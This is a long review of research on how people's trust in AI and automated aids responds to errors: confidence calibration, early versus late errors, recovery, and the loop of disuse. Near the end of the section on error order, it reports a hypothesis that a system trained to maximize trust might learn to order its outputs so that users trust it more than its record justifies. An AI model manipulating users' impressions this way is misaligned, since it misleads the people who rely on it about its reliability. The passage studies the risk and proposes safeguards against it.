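Li and Steyvers asked whether people can learn to correct for an AI whose confidence is always miscalibrated in the same way. They randomly assigned 200 participants to one of four AIs, each of which was right half the time. The AIs differed in how their stated confidence related to their accuracy, and nobody told participants what the relation was. After each judgment, participants learned whether they were right and earned one cent if they were.

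| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to read the overconfident and underconfident AIs as well as the standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the last ten trials.

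Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model that has two steps. The first turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into the accuracy the user expects, v. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1 for 73%, 2 for 88% and −2 for 12%:

log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c.

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers expected accuracy at every level of confidence, and w is sensitivity to the stated confidence. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value, while a user with w = 0 ignores it. On average, users began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they expected an answer given with 50% confidence to be right 65% of the time and one given with 88% confidence to be right 88% of the time.

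In the second step, the user learns whether the AI was right and revises both numbers. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate times the surprise, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus v. Sensitivity changes by its own learning rate times the surprise times the log-odds of c. A confident error therefore lowers sensitivity, while an unconfident error raises it, because the low stated confidence was a useful warning. Each number has separate learning rates for right and wrong answers.

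With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after successes. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes. Participants were randomly assigned to an AI, so a general tendency to give errors more weight can't explain both results. Both fit Li and Steyvers' view that people learn most from the most informative outcomes, which are confident errors when the AI is overconfident and unconfident successes when it is underconfident.

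The learning rates for sensitivity showed the opposite pattern. They were 0.55 after successes and 0.05 after errors with the overconfident AI, and 0.04 after successes and 0.49 after errors with the underconfident AI. The two lowest rates are probably the least certain, because they belong to answers with confidence near 50%. Such answers have log-odds close to zero, so they hardly change sensitivity whatever the learning rate is.

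Suppose an average user of the overconfident AI sees it give a wrong answer with 88% confidence. The surprise is −0.88, so baseline trust falls by 0.40 (0.46 × 0.88). If the answer had been right, the surprise would have been only 0.12, and baseline trust would have risen by 0.035 (0.29 × 0.12). The fall is more than 11 times the rise, but the difference in learning rates accounts for a factor of only 1.6. The remaining factor of about 7 arises because the error was more surprising than a right answer would have been, and it would be the same for an unbiased learner. After the error, the user expects the next answer given with 88% confidence to be right 80% of the time. For an answer given with 50% confidence, the expectation drops from 65% to 55%.

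In this model, baseline trust can fall even as people come to trust high-confidence answers more. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence rose to nearly 3. By the end, people expected answers with 50% confidence to be right only about 13% of the time, but they expected answers with 88% confidence to be right about 98% of the time, more than they had at the start.

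The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Of the people who used it, 44% judged 60% or fewer of the answers correctly over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These low scorers' sensitivity to the AI's confidence ended near zero (0.01), so they had learned to ignore that confidence but not to treat high confidence as a sign of error. Those who succeeded ended with a sensitivity of −2.15.

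### Slow recovery and fast learning

Dhuliawala and colleagues found that five confident errors lowered people's bets for the next 45 trials, which seems to conflict with Li and Steyvers's finding that people adapted well to an overconfident AI within 50 trials.

The studies disagree much less when they are compared on the same behavior. Li and Steyvers measured only whether people judged the AI's answers correctly, and on that measure the people in the betting study who had seen five confident errors also ended up close to the control group. Those people did continue to bet less, but Li and Steyvers did not measure bets. The participants in Li and Steyvers's study may also have learned to tell when the AI was right while remaining reluctant to risk much on it.

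The AIs also differed in consistency. Each of Li and Steyvers' AIs kept the same relation between confidence and accuracy throughout, so users could learn about that relation from every answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues' AI was dependable for ten trials, misleading for five and then dependable again. Its users could not know that it would stay dependable, and those who had seen the meaning of a confidence figure change once had good reason to keep their bets small.

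These explanations would be easy to test by adding bets to Li and Steyvers' task, or by having one of their AIs give a short run of misleading answers. If bets stayed low even with an AI whose behavior never changed, the caution could not be due to fear of another such run.

### How often current models guess

Both experiments used simulated AIs, but real language models also give wrong answers when they could have admitted that they did not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search for information and are told to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including partly correct answers and non-answers.

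Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's next models, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

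A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, so roughly one in five of the answers it gave was wrong (leaving out partly correct ones). For Gemini 4 Carbon, which got 58% right, it was about one in 14. The test does not measure how confident a wrong answer sounds, and its questions are harder than most questions people ask, so these figures are not estimates of how often users encounter confident errors.

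Differences between models still affect what users can learn. Li and Steyvers' participants succeeded with AIs whose confidence always meant the same thing. Someone who has learned from Gemini 4 Argon that an unhedged answer is nearly always right would be misled by one from GPT-6.2 Astra, and may have to see several confident errors before adjusting.

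## Errors that come early and errors that come late

In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the five confident errors came on trials 11 to 15 of 60. The same errors might have reduced trust more if they had come at the start or the end. An order effect is a difference in final trust caused only by the order in which the same successes and errors occur. Researchers call it primacy when early events affect trust more, and recency when late events do.

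The plain counting rule uses only totals, so any order effect contradicts it. Suppose a user starts out expecting 80% reliability, as firmly as if they had already seen four successes and one error. If the aid gets its first answer wrong, the estimate falls by 13 points, to 67%. If it gets 20 answers right and then one wrong, the estimate falls by less than 4 points, from 96% to 92%. But 20 successes after the early error would also bring the estimate to 92%. A steeper drop after an early error is therefore not enough to show primacy, because trust must still be lower once the two records are equal.

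There are two main reasons to expect a primacy effect, in which early errors reduce trust more than late ones. First, an early error may create a lasting impression that affects how the user interprets everything afterwards. Someone who has decided that a transcription app is inaccurate may blame it for a garbled name that the speaker mumbled. Second, a user who sees an early error has little other experience of the aid, so their trust can fall so far that they stop using it and never see it do better.

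A late error may reduce trust more than an early one because it is fresher in memory and leaves no time for trust to recover. Giving more weight to recent errors can also be sensible if the aid may have broken down or changed.

### Evidence that early errors do more harm

Some of the evidence that early errors harm trust more comes from studies of robots. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) tested people in difficult robot-handling scenarios that forced them to use the robot's autonomous mode, and varied when the robot became unreliable. Drops in reliability affected people's trust and when and how often they switched modes, but people tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) then tracked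 trust while people were using the robot. *Second chance for a first impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) cites this 2013 study as showing that early unreliability affected trust more than later unreliability.

Tolmeijer and colleagues had 201 people use a housing website in three sessions, two days apart, to find the one home out of 12 that met a list of requirements. Participants could ask an automated adviser for a recommendation and check it against the list. In each session, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. The researchers tested all eight possible sequences of good and bad sessions, with 24 to 26 people in each, and gave everyone a trust questionnaire after every session.

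People who had only one good session trusted the adviser more on average when that session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013). The order made no significant difference for people who had two good sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, mostly when an adviser has been right in only one session.

However, they averaged each person's trust over all three sessions, and this would produce the same kind of gap even if a user's trust simply matched the share of good sessions so far. If the good session comes first, that share is 100%, then 50%, then 33%, which averages 61%. If it comes last, the share is 0%, then 0%, then 33%, which averages 11%. The averages differ by 50 points, even though both users end at 33% and the order has no effect on their final trust.

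Other results from the experiment show no sign of primacy. Trust fell significantly when a bad session followed a good one. In the group that had a bad session and then two good ones, trust rose after each good session. Each rating therefore seems to have depended heavily on the latest session. The first search of the third session allows a cleaner comparison, because by then some people had had a good session followed by a bad one, and others the reverse. According to the published proportions, about 29 of 50 people (58%) asked for advice after the good-then-bad order, and about 34 of 52 (65%) did after the bad-then-good order. The difference is in the direction of recency but is small enough to be due to chance.

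*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) provides better evidence of primacy. Its data come from 111 people who looked at 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half of the participants saw all the right labels first, and the rest saw the same pictures in the opposite order. About half of each group had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the others knew little or nothing about it. Participants judged whether each label was right and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

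People with training trusted the classifier significantly less on average when its errors came first (p < 0.001). The order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier either way, probably because they could not recognize many of its errors.

These averages have the same flaw as those in the housing study. Someone who just counted right and wrong labels would average 80% over the eight ratings if the right ones came first and 17% if the wrong ones did, but would end at 47.5% in both cases. The final estimates of accuracy do not have this flaw, and they show true primacy. Trained people who had seen the errors first estimated that the classifier was less accurate than those who had seen them last (p < 0.001), although both groups had seen the same labels. A trust questionnaire at the end gave weaker evidence, as the effect of order just missed significance (p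 = 0.055).

The trained participants' comments suggest that many had made up their minds early. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight said their trust had risen as the classifier improved. Eleven said they had never trusted it, and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but found the early mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

Even so, primacy in this experiment need not be a bias. Some species were hard to identify, and people who are unsure about a label can reasonably consider the classifier's record. After 21 labels that were mostly or entirely wrong, a doubtful label is probably wrong too, whereas someone who started with 19 right labels would have good reason to accept it. If this explains the result, the effect should disappear when people learn after each picture whether the label was right.

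### One false alarm in 14 pictures

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that trust was lowest after a late error. Their 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting teenagers. They reviewed an AI's labels for 14 pictures and saw the correct label after each one. The AI either made no errors or made one false alarm, on the first picture, on the last or at a random point in between. The false alarms were either severe or minor, according to ratings from 117 other people. At the end, participants answered a trust questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores with both settings combined.

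| Type of false alarm | On the first picture | At a random point | On the last picture | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A minor false alarm made almost no difference to trust, whenever it came. A severe one lowered trust, most of all when it came last. The researchers found significant differences between individual groups only in the military setting, where people who had seen a severe false alarm at the end trusted the AI 0.7 to 0.9 points less than people who had seen a minor one or none.

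However, if recency matters, a severe error should do more harm at the end than at the start, and Freel and colleagues don't list this difference among the significant ones. Average trust was 2.72 when the severe error came at the end and 2.98 when it came at the start. With about 45 people in each group, that gap of 0.26 points would probably fall just short of significance even without a correction for the number of comparisons. Even the two groups in the last column, which saw no errors, differ by 0.14 points. Timing did have a significant overall effect when the researchers left out the people who had seen no errors (p = 0.047), so there is some evidence of recency, but it isn't strong.

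Other studies of severe errors have conflicting results. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Luebbers and others in which a robot's failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than an earlier failure did. They contrast it with the household-robot story by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors lowered trust more when they came at the beginning.

### Early failure and later checking

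An early failure can also change what people do long afterwards. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied this with 88 engineering students, who spent two days learning to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. On the third day, an automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check the relevant readings before accepting its diagnosis. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them always to check.

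At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones, depending on the group. For half of the students this was the aid's first failure, while the others had already seen it fail at the start.

Reichenbach and colleagues followed trust over time in the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses. The failure at the start sharply reduced trust, and the drop was still visible five correct diagnoses later. The researchers estimate that about 20 successes were needed to make up for it, though the last rating before the second failure came after only 15. Among students who saw no early failure, trust rose at first, then fell slightly below its starting level after the failure at the end.

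The researchers did not test for an order effect, but these ratings allow a rough test. Students who had seen one failure and then a long run of successes were back near their initial level of trust, while those who had seen a long run of successes and then one failure were slightly below theirs. Order therefore seems to have made little difference to trust, with recent outcomes counting at most slightly more than earlier ones.

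The effect on behavior lasted longer. Students who had seen the early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among those who had not, and the gap did not shrink significantly over two hours. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who were seeing the aid fail for the first time. It made no significant difference whether five or 20 correct diagnoses had come before.

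The early failure was useful here because it kept students checking after their trust had recovered. But the study compared students who had already seen a failure with students who had not, so it does not show an order effect. To find out whether the failure had to come early, the researchers would have needed another group that first saw one halfway through.

### When researchers ask about trust

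The same failure can seem more or less harmful depending on when researchers measure trust. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials in which people took nine four-minute rides in a slow driverless pod and rated their trust after each. On one ride, the pod drove toward what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimeters short of it and lost all power. This happened on the first ride for 25 people and on the fifth for another 25.

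Trust fell by about the same amount after the early failure as after the late one. After the late failure it recovered at once, and by the seventh ride it was higher than just before the failure. After the early failure it rose slowly, taking about seven rides to return to its starting level. Yet after the ninth ride, when everyone had had eight good rides and one bad one, the two groups gave identical ratings, as the plain counting rule predicts.

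If Proctor had stopped after the seventh ride, the trials would have suggested that early failures harm trust more than late ones. With only one questionnaire, given after the ninth ride, timing would have seemed to make no difference. If the late failure had come on the ninth ride, the final ratings would probably have shown a recency effect, because trust would have had no time to recover. The exact course of the recovery is uncertain because the trials were small pilot studies and the two groups took part in separate ones.

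Differences in measurement can explain much of the conflict between studies. A single rating at the end, which Freel and colleagues used, favors recency because a late error is still fresh and no success has followed it. An average over the whole session favors primacy because trust that falls early stays low for more of the ratings. The 2013 study by Desai and colleagues was partly a response to this problem. They argue that a rating after the run is open to both primacy and recency.

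The average trust rating shows how much people trusted an aid while using it, and the final rating is a better guide to what they will do next.

The timing of the measurement can't explain all the results, though. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, the trained participants estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end, when the late errors were fresh in their minds, yet the early errors still affected their estimates more. Their experiment differed from Freel and colleagues' in at least two other ways that could matter. It had 21 errors instead of one, and participants had to spot them without help.

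Research on language models has not resolved the question either. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people saw a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered, quickly at first and then more slowly. Because everyone saw the error at the same point, the study can't show whether a later one would have reduced trust more.

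### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would show everyone the same errors but randomly assign whether they came at the start, in the middle or at the end of a long series of answers. It would tell people after each answer whether the AI was right, then give every group the same additional run of correct answers. If the groups' trust converged, the order effect would have been temporary, while a remaining gap would show that early errors (primacy) or late errors (recency) had a lasting, larger effect.

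Most participants would rate their trust throughout, but some would rate it only at the end, in case frequent ratings change the result. The experiment should also measure reliance, which many studies leave out. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 recent studies and found that 24 measured trust only by asking people about it.

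Two additions would help explain any order effect. First, half of the participants could be free to stop consulting the aid, while the other half saw every answer. If early errors had the larger effect only in the group that was free to stop, the likely reason would be that those participants had missed the later successes. Second, some participants could come back a day later. The extra effect of a late error should shrink overnight if it comes from the error being fresh in memory, but there is less reason for it to fade if people think the aid has broken.

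Researchers would also need larger groups, of about 100 people each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between Freel and colleagues' early and late severe errors.

Freel and colleagues warn that a product could order its outputs to end "on a high note", leaving users with more trust than its record justifies. For example, a research tool could list its least reliable findings first and finish with some that are easy to confirm. A system trained to maximize engagement or trust might learn to do this without anyone intending it. The researchers suggest that products show outputs in chronological order, that closing summaries reflect the whole interaction, and that systems handling sensitive outputs keep tamper-proof logs.

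Freel and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they did not test a product that reorders its outputs. Their results suggest that putting errors first would raise trust only slightly. People who saw a minor error first trusted the AI no more than people who saw it last, and for a severe error the difference was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The tactic could backfire with expert users, because participants with entomology training thought less of the classifier when its errors came first.

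## Recovery after errors and damage that lasts

Recovery is the return of trust while the AI performs correctly after an error, without an apology, explanation or other repair. Only an early error leaves enough time for trust to recover before the session ends.

Suppose a user's trust in a translation app falls from 80 to 60 after an error, then rises to 68 after ten correct translations. Recovery is still incomplete. If trust returns to 80 after 30 more correct translations, recovery was slow but complete. The loss is permanent only if trust would stay below 80 no matter how long the app kept working correctly, which an hour-long experiment can't establish.

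Someone who follows the plain counting rule also recovers trust slowly, so slow recovery doesn't necessarily mean that a person is holding a grudge. After s successes and f errors, undoing the effect of one more error takes s / f further successes. For example, after nine successes and one error, another error lowers the estimated success rate from 0.90 to 0.82, and nine more successes bring it back to 0.90 (18 out of 20). After 98 successes and two errors, another error lowers the estimate by only about 0.01, but undoing it takes 49 successes.

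Trust can also return to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the error. If all ten of those later answers had been right, the first user's estimate would have been 0.95. To measure how much an error has lowered trust, researchers therefore need a comparison group that never saw the error.

### Trust that came back within a session

In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, Chang, Torres and Stuart (2025) had nine people wear a robotic gripper on one arm and move foam blocks with it. When the wearer spoke a command, a researcher secretly closed the gripper. The wearer could also close it by moving their wrist. The gripper worked properly for the first 27 grasps, stopped before fully closing in 12 of the next 27, and worked properly for the last 27. The wearers filled in a trust questionnaire after every nine grasps.

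Trust fell during the errors, although wearers nearly always finished the grasp themselves and did not drop significantly more blocks. Once the errors stopped, trust returned to about its earlier level, even though the questionnaire asked about the whole experience since the start. By the end, the gripper had failed on 12 of 81 grasps, so its overall success rate was 85%, down from 100% before the errors. The wearers seem to have rated how the gripper was working at the time rather than its overall record.

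One change in behavior remained after the errors stopped. Just after the gripper stopped moving, wearers built up force on the handle faster in the last phase than in the first. They may have been more ready to step in, or just more practiced. The study had only nine participants, so it could also have missed a remaining loss of trust.

*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) improved on the researchers' earlier experiment with an industrial robot arm, in which many participants had not noticed the errors. This time the researchers told participants that the eyes or arrows on the robot's display pointed to the arm's next target. In the middle of the second block, the display pointed to the wrong target twice in a row, and 25 of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed. Another 14 people had a blank display and so saw no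 errors. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Display | After 12 correct movements | After the block with two errors | After 12 more correct movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 | 2.36 | 3.39 |
| Arrows | 4.14 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| Blank (no errors) | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.96 |

People regained about three-quarters of the trust they had lost. The remaining shortfall was not statistically significant, but each group had only 14 people, so this is weak evidence of full recovery. People who saw eyes and people who saw a blank display had equal trust after the first block, but by the end trust was 0.57 points lower in the group that saw eyes, which suggests that recovery was incomplete. The initial drop was probably also larger than the table shows, because six correct movements came between the second error and the next rating. When Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch repeated the experiment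 with 42 new people, average trust again fell after the errors and rose in the last block.

Drivers' trust also recovered in *How Can I Trust You?*, in which 20 people rated their trust eight times during a simulated drive of about 15 minutes. Near the start, the automated car twice swerved strongly toward the next lane. Trust fell immediately after the first swerve. It was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it fully recovered over the next two ratings. The drivers, who could watch videos while the car drove, also looked at the road more after the swerves. This effect faded about as quickly as it had appeared, while trust took longer to return than to fall. However, the eye-tracking data came in one-minute blocks, which may have been too coarse to show a slower decline.

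Two other driving-simulator studies included groups that experienced no malfunction. In the first, with 31 people, the malfunction made the car slow down and stop safely at the roadside. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, then returned to 5.7 after the car next overtook another vehicle. By the end of the main drive, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car as much as those who had not. Matching the other group is better evidence of full recovery than returning to an earlier trust level, but the groups were small and everyone had already seen a harmless malfunction during practice.

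Conditions in these experiments favored recovery. The faults did no real harm, they stopped completely, and most participants kept watching the system work whether they trusted it or not. When recovery has been slower, at least one of these conditions was usually missing. In Lee and Moray's experiment, for example, operators could switch a faulty pump to manual control, and their trust did not fully recover.

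### When performance recovers but trust may not

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, examined a longer period of bad advice. They had 131 people classify 216 pictures with advice from a simulated AI. Some people sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 pictures. Its accuracy then dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% in three successive blocks of 24, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

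The researchers scored how well people told the two categories apart, where 0 meant guessing. The average score was 0.95 in an earlier session without advice, 2.0 with advice before the bad advice began, between 1.3 and 1.4 while it lasted, and 2.0 afterwards. People therefore still benefited from the AI after the bad advice, and their reported use of it also returned to the initial level.

Recovered performance shows that most people had not given up on the AI, but not that their opinion of it recovered. Someone who accepted the same share of the advice throughout would do worse when the advice got worse and better when it improved, without changing their opinion of the AI.

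Participants also rated their trust and distrust five times. According to the results section, trust was lower and distrust was higher at the end of the bad phase than before it, and neither moved back during the last 72 pictures. But according to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, and the signs of the regression estimates would ordinarily mean the same. The conclusion matches the results section, and Peters and Scharlau had predicted that trust would fall and distrust would rise. The data are public, so another researcher could check which version is correct. Until someone does, this is weak evidence that trust can stay low after performance recovers.

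If trust did stay low, it may be because people didn't know the advice had improved. They seem to have received feedback only during practice, so they had to judge the AI by whether it agreed with them.

### Reliability that rises while trust falls

A system can improve gradually instead of failing once and returning to normal. Trust shows hysteresis when it depends on a system's past reliability as well as its current reliability. Suppose two people use aids that are now right 80% of the time, but one aid has improved from 50% and the other has declined from 100%. Hysteresis would be present if the person whose aid improved trusted it less than the other person trusted theirs.

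Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Over 300 trials, participants judged which color was dominant in an image, with a recommendation from an automated aid. In one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust began high and declined. In the other group, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but trust still declined. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust increased.

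Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to rebuild once people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using a system only when it is reliable enough. The contrast between starting at 50% and 70% reliability supports this advice but does not show how much reliability is enough. On a question with two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, and few products would be released with that accuracy. Participants also received no feedback on their accuracy, so the aid's improvement was hard to see, especially for people who were unsure of their own judgment. Consistent with this, trust followed reliability more closely when people had more self-confidence.

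Two follow-up experiments from the same research group did not replicate the result. Both used images that mixed blue and orange squares or pixels in a ratio of 51 to 49. Reliability rose or fell by 10 percentage points after every 50 trials. Each experiment's results come from 80 people.

The first, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), had people give their own answer before they saw the aid's. Trust did not change significantly in either group, and the groups did not differ. Reliance followed reliability only weakly. When the aid disagreed with people's first answers, the share they changed rose by about 2 percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about 3 per block as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering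 first may have changed how people saw the advice.

In the second follow-up, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told people the right answer after every trial. They expected this to make trust follow the aid's reliability. Instead, trust stayed level in both groups. People whose aid had started out perfect trusted it more throughout, even in the last block, when it was right half the time and the other group's aid was always right.

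Someone who only counted successes and errors would also show hysteresis in this experiment, but of a different kind. The table shows the reliability that person would estimate at the end of each block.

| Aid's current reliability | Estimate if reliability has been rising | Estimate if reliability has been falling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 55% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 80% | 65% | 90% |
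| 90% | 70% | 95% |
| 100% | 75% | 100% |

At every level of reliability, the two estimates are 25 points apart, because each includes the earlier blocks. Hysteresis therefore doesn't prove a bias against systems that once performed badly. But people who estimated reliability by counting would change their estimates throughout the session, and both groups would reach 75% after the last block. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, each group's trust stayed level and the gap between the groups remained, which looks more like a first impression that didn't change with later evidence.

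That result needs confirmation. The published statistics suggest that the analysis treated repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which would make a chance difference between the groups more likely to appear statistically significant. Participants also gave their first rating only after ten trials, so nobody knows whether the groups differed at the start.

Trust that persists after an aid gets worse can do as much harm as lasting distrust. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people's accuracy followed the aid's reliability more closely in the group that started with a perfect aid. This group had probably come to depend on the aid more, and so lost more accuracy as it got worse.

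### The loop of disuse

The participants in these experiments had to keep looking at the aid's recommendations. Outside a laboratory, people can stop using a system they distrust, and this can turn a temporary loss of trust into a permanent one:

1. An error lowers the user's estimate of the system's reliability below the level at which they think it is worth using.
2. The user stops using it.
3. They no longer see its answers, including the correct ones.
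4. Their estimate stays too low, so they have no reason to start again.

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time without help, so they use an aid only while they estimate its reliability at 70% or more. They have seen three correct answers and one error, so they estimate 75%. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate falls to 60% (3 out of 5) and they stop. If the next two answers are right and the third is wrong, the estimate is 71% (5 out of 7) and they continue. In the first case, two more correct answers would also have brought the estimate to 71%, but the user didn't see them because they had stopped using the aid.

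This user gives every success and error equal weight, and an error does harm because the user has little experience with the aid when it occurs. If the aid is actually right 80% of the time, 36% of such users would see an error in its next two answers. A single error would be enough to make them abandon an aid that performs better than they do.

People who overestimate an aid keep using it, see its errors and correct their estimate, but people who underestimate it may not use it enough to find out that they are wrong. The average opinion of a good system can therefore end up too low, even if every user learns without bias. Jerker Denrell and James March described this general effect in 2001 in their work on how organizations learn. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

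Whether people can escape this loop depends partly on what they can see when they aren't using the system. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) builds this distinction into a mathematical model. An air traffic controller can watch how well a radar works without accepting its information, but an office worker can judge a photocopier's automatic sorting only by using it. The loop is a much greater risk for systems like the photocopier's sorting.

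In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who can see how well the automation works moves their belief about it part of the way toward its true capability at each step. When they can't see how well it works, their belief drifts back toward their initial belief. Trust then moves a fraction of the way toward the current belief, so it lags behind. If that fraction is one-fifth and belief drops from 0.80 to 0.60, trust falls from 0.80 to 0.76 in the first step and to 0.73 in the second. Trust would be just as slow to rise after belief improved. Gao and Lee call this resistance to change "inertia."

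Reliance changes even less readily than trust. In the model, the operator compares their trust in the automation with their confidence in manual control. They switch to the automation when their preference for it rises above an upper threshold, and to manual control when it falls below a lower one. An operator who has just switched to manual control will therefore not switch back after a small gain in trust, because their preference must rise from the lower threshold to the upper one.

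Unlike in the counting example, a user can get out of the loop here because their belief drifts back toward its initial value. Suppose a user's belief began at 0.80, had fallen to 0.60 when they stopped using the system, and then recovers one-tenth of the remaining distance at each step. After seven steps it passes 0.70, which could lead them to try again. If it had begun at 0.65, it would never reach 0.70. In this model, a good initial reputation helps a system even after a user has abandoned it. But the drift is an assumption, and the beliefs of people who remember an error well may not drift at all.

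The argument for the loop of disuse is sound, but the recovery experiments described above give little evidence of how common the loop is, because few of them let people stop seeing the system. The loop also can't explain why trust fell in Rittenberg and colleagues' improving group, since those participants saw every recommendation. Their difficulty was that they did not learn which recommendations were right.

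### What happens over days and weeks

There is little evidence on how trust recovers over more than one session. Lee and Moray's experiment lasted three days. The housing-website study by Tolmeijer and colleagues shows that trust can rise again across two-day gaps between sessions, but its adviser changed from always wrong to always right, a much clearer change than most users see. Researchers have also found that drivers' trust in adaptive cruise control grew over the first days and weeks of use, but this is different from recovery after an error.

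The evidence on AI that answers questions, including language models, covers only the minutes after an error. In the trivia experiment, people saw 17 more answers after the early error, and the betting experiment ended about five minutes after the confident errors. Neither experiment can show whether someone who catches a chatbot making a serious error today will trust it less next week.

Trust could recover better or worse over longer periods. People may forget an error or hear from colleagues that the system works well. The company may release a new version, which gives users good reason to reconsider what they learned from the old one. But people may also find another tool in that time, and once they stop using the system, they can stay away because they no longer see it work well.

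A long study also has to keep surveying people who stop using the system. Suppose that after an error, 60 users rate their trust at 75 and another 40 rate theirs at 40, for an average of 61. If those 40 leave and nobody's trust changes, a survey of only the remaining users a month later will average 75, which will look like a recovery of 14 points.

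## Trust when users cannot see whether the AI was right

In many of the experiments described so far, people learned after each answer whether the AI had been right. Researchers call this outcome feedback. Users of real systems often do not get it, but they still form an opinion of the AI.

### Never, late or only in some cases

Sometimes the user never learns whether the AI was right. A manager who asks a chatbot to summarize a 90-page report, and doesn't read the report, won't find out that the summary left out the main objection. In other cases the user finds out late. A gardener who asks an AI in February how hard to prune an apple tree must wait until autumn to see the crop, and even then a poor crop could be due to the weather. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, mention long-term investment and matchmaking as other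 areas with long delays.

Users may also find out whether the AI was right only in some cases, and its advice can determine which ones. Suppose a company uses an AI to screen 100 job applicants, 40 of whom would do the job well. The AI recommends 20 people, the company hires them all, and 16 do well. To the company, the AI appears to be right 80% of the time. The company never learns that the AI also passed over 24 of the 40 good applicants. Similarly, people who stop using a system they distrust no longer see its successes.

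When people cannot see whether an AI's answer is right, they have to rely on other signs of correctness. They can consider whether the answer matches their own judgment, sounds plausible given what they know, or looks like the work of someone competent.

### Agreement with the user's own judgment

Judging an AI by how often it agrees with you makes some sense. If you are both usually right, you will usually agree, so frequent disagreement is a bad sign. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for questions with two possible answers. If the user is right with probability a, the AI is right with probability b, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

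ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

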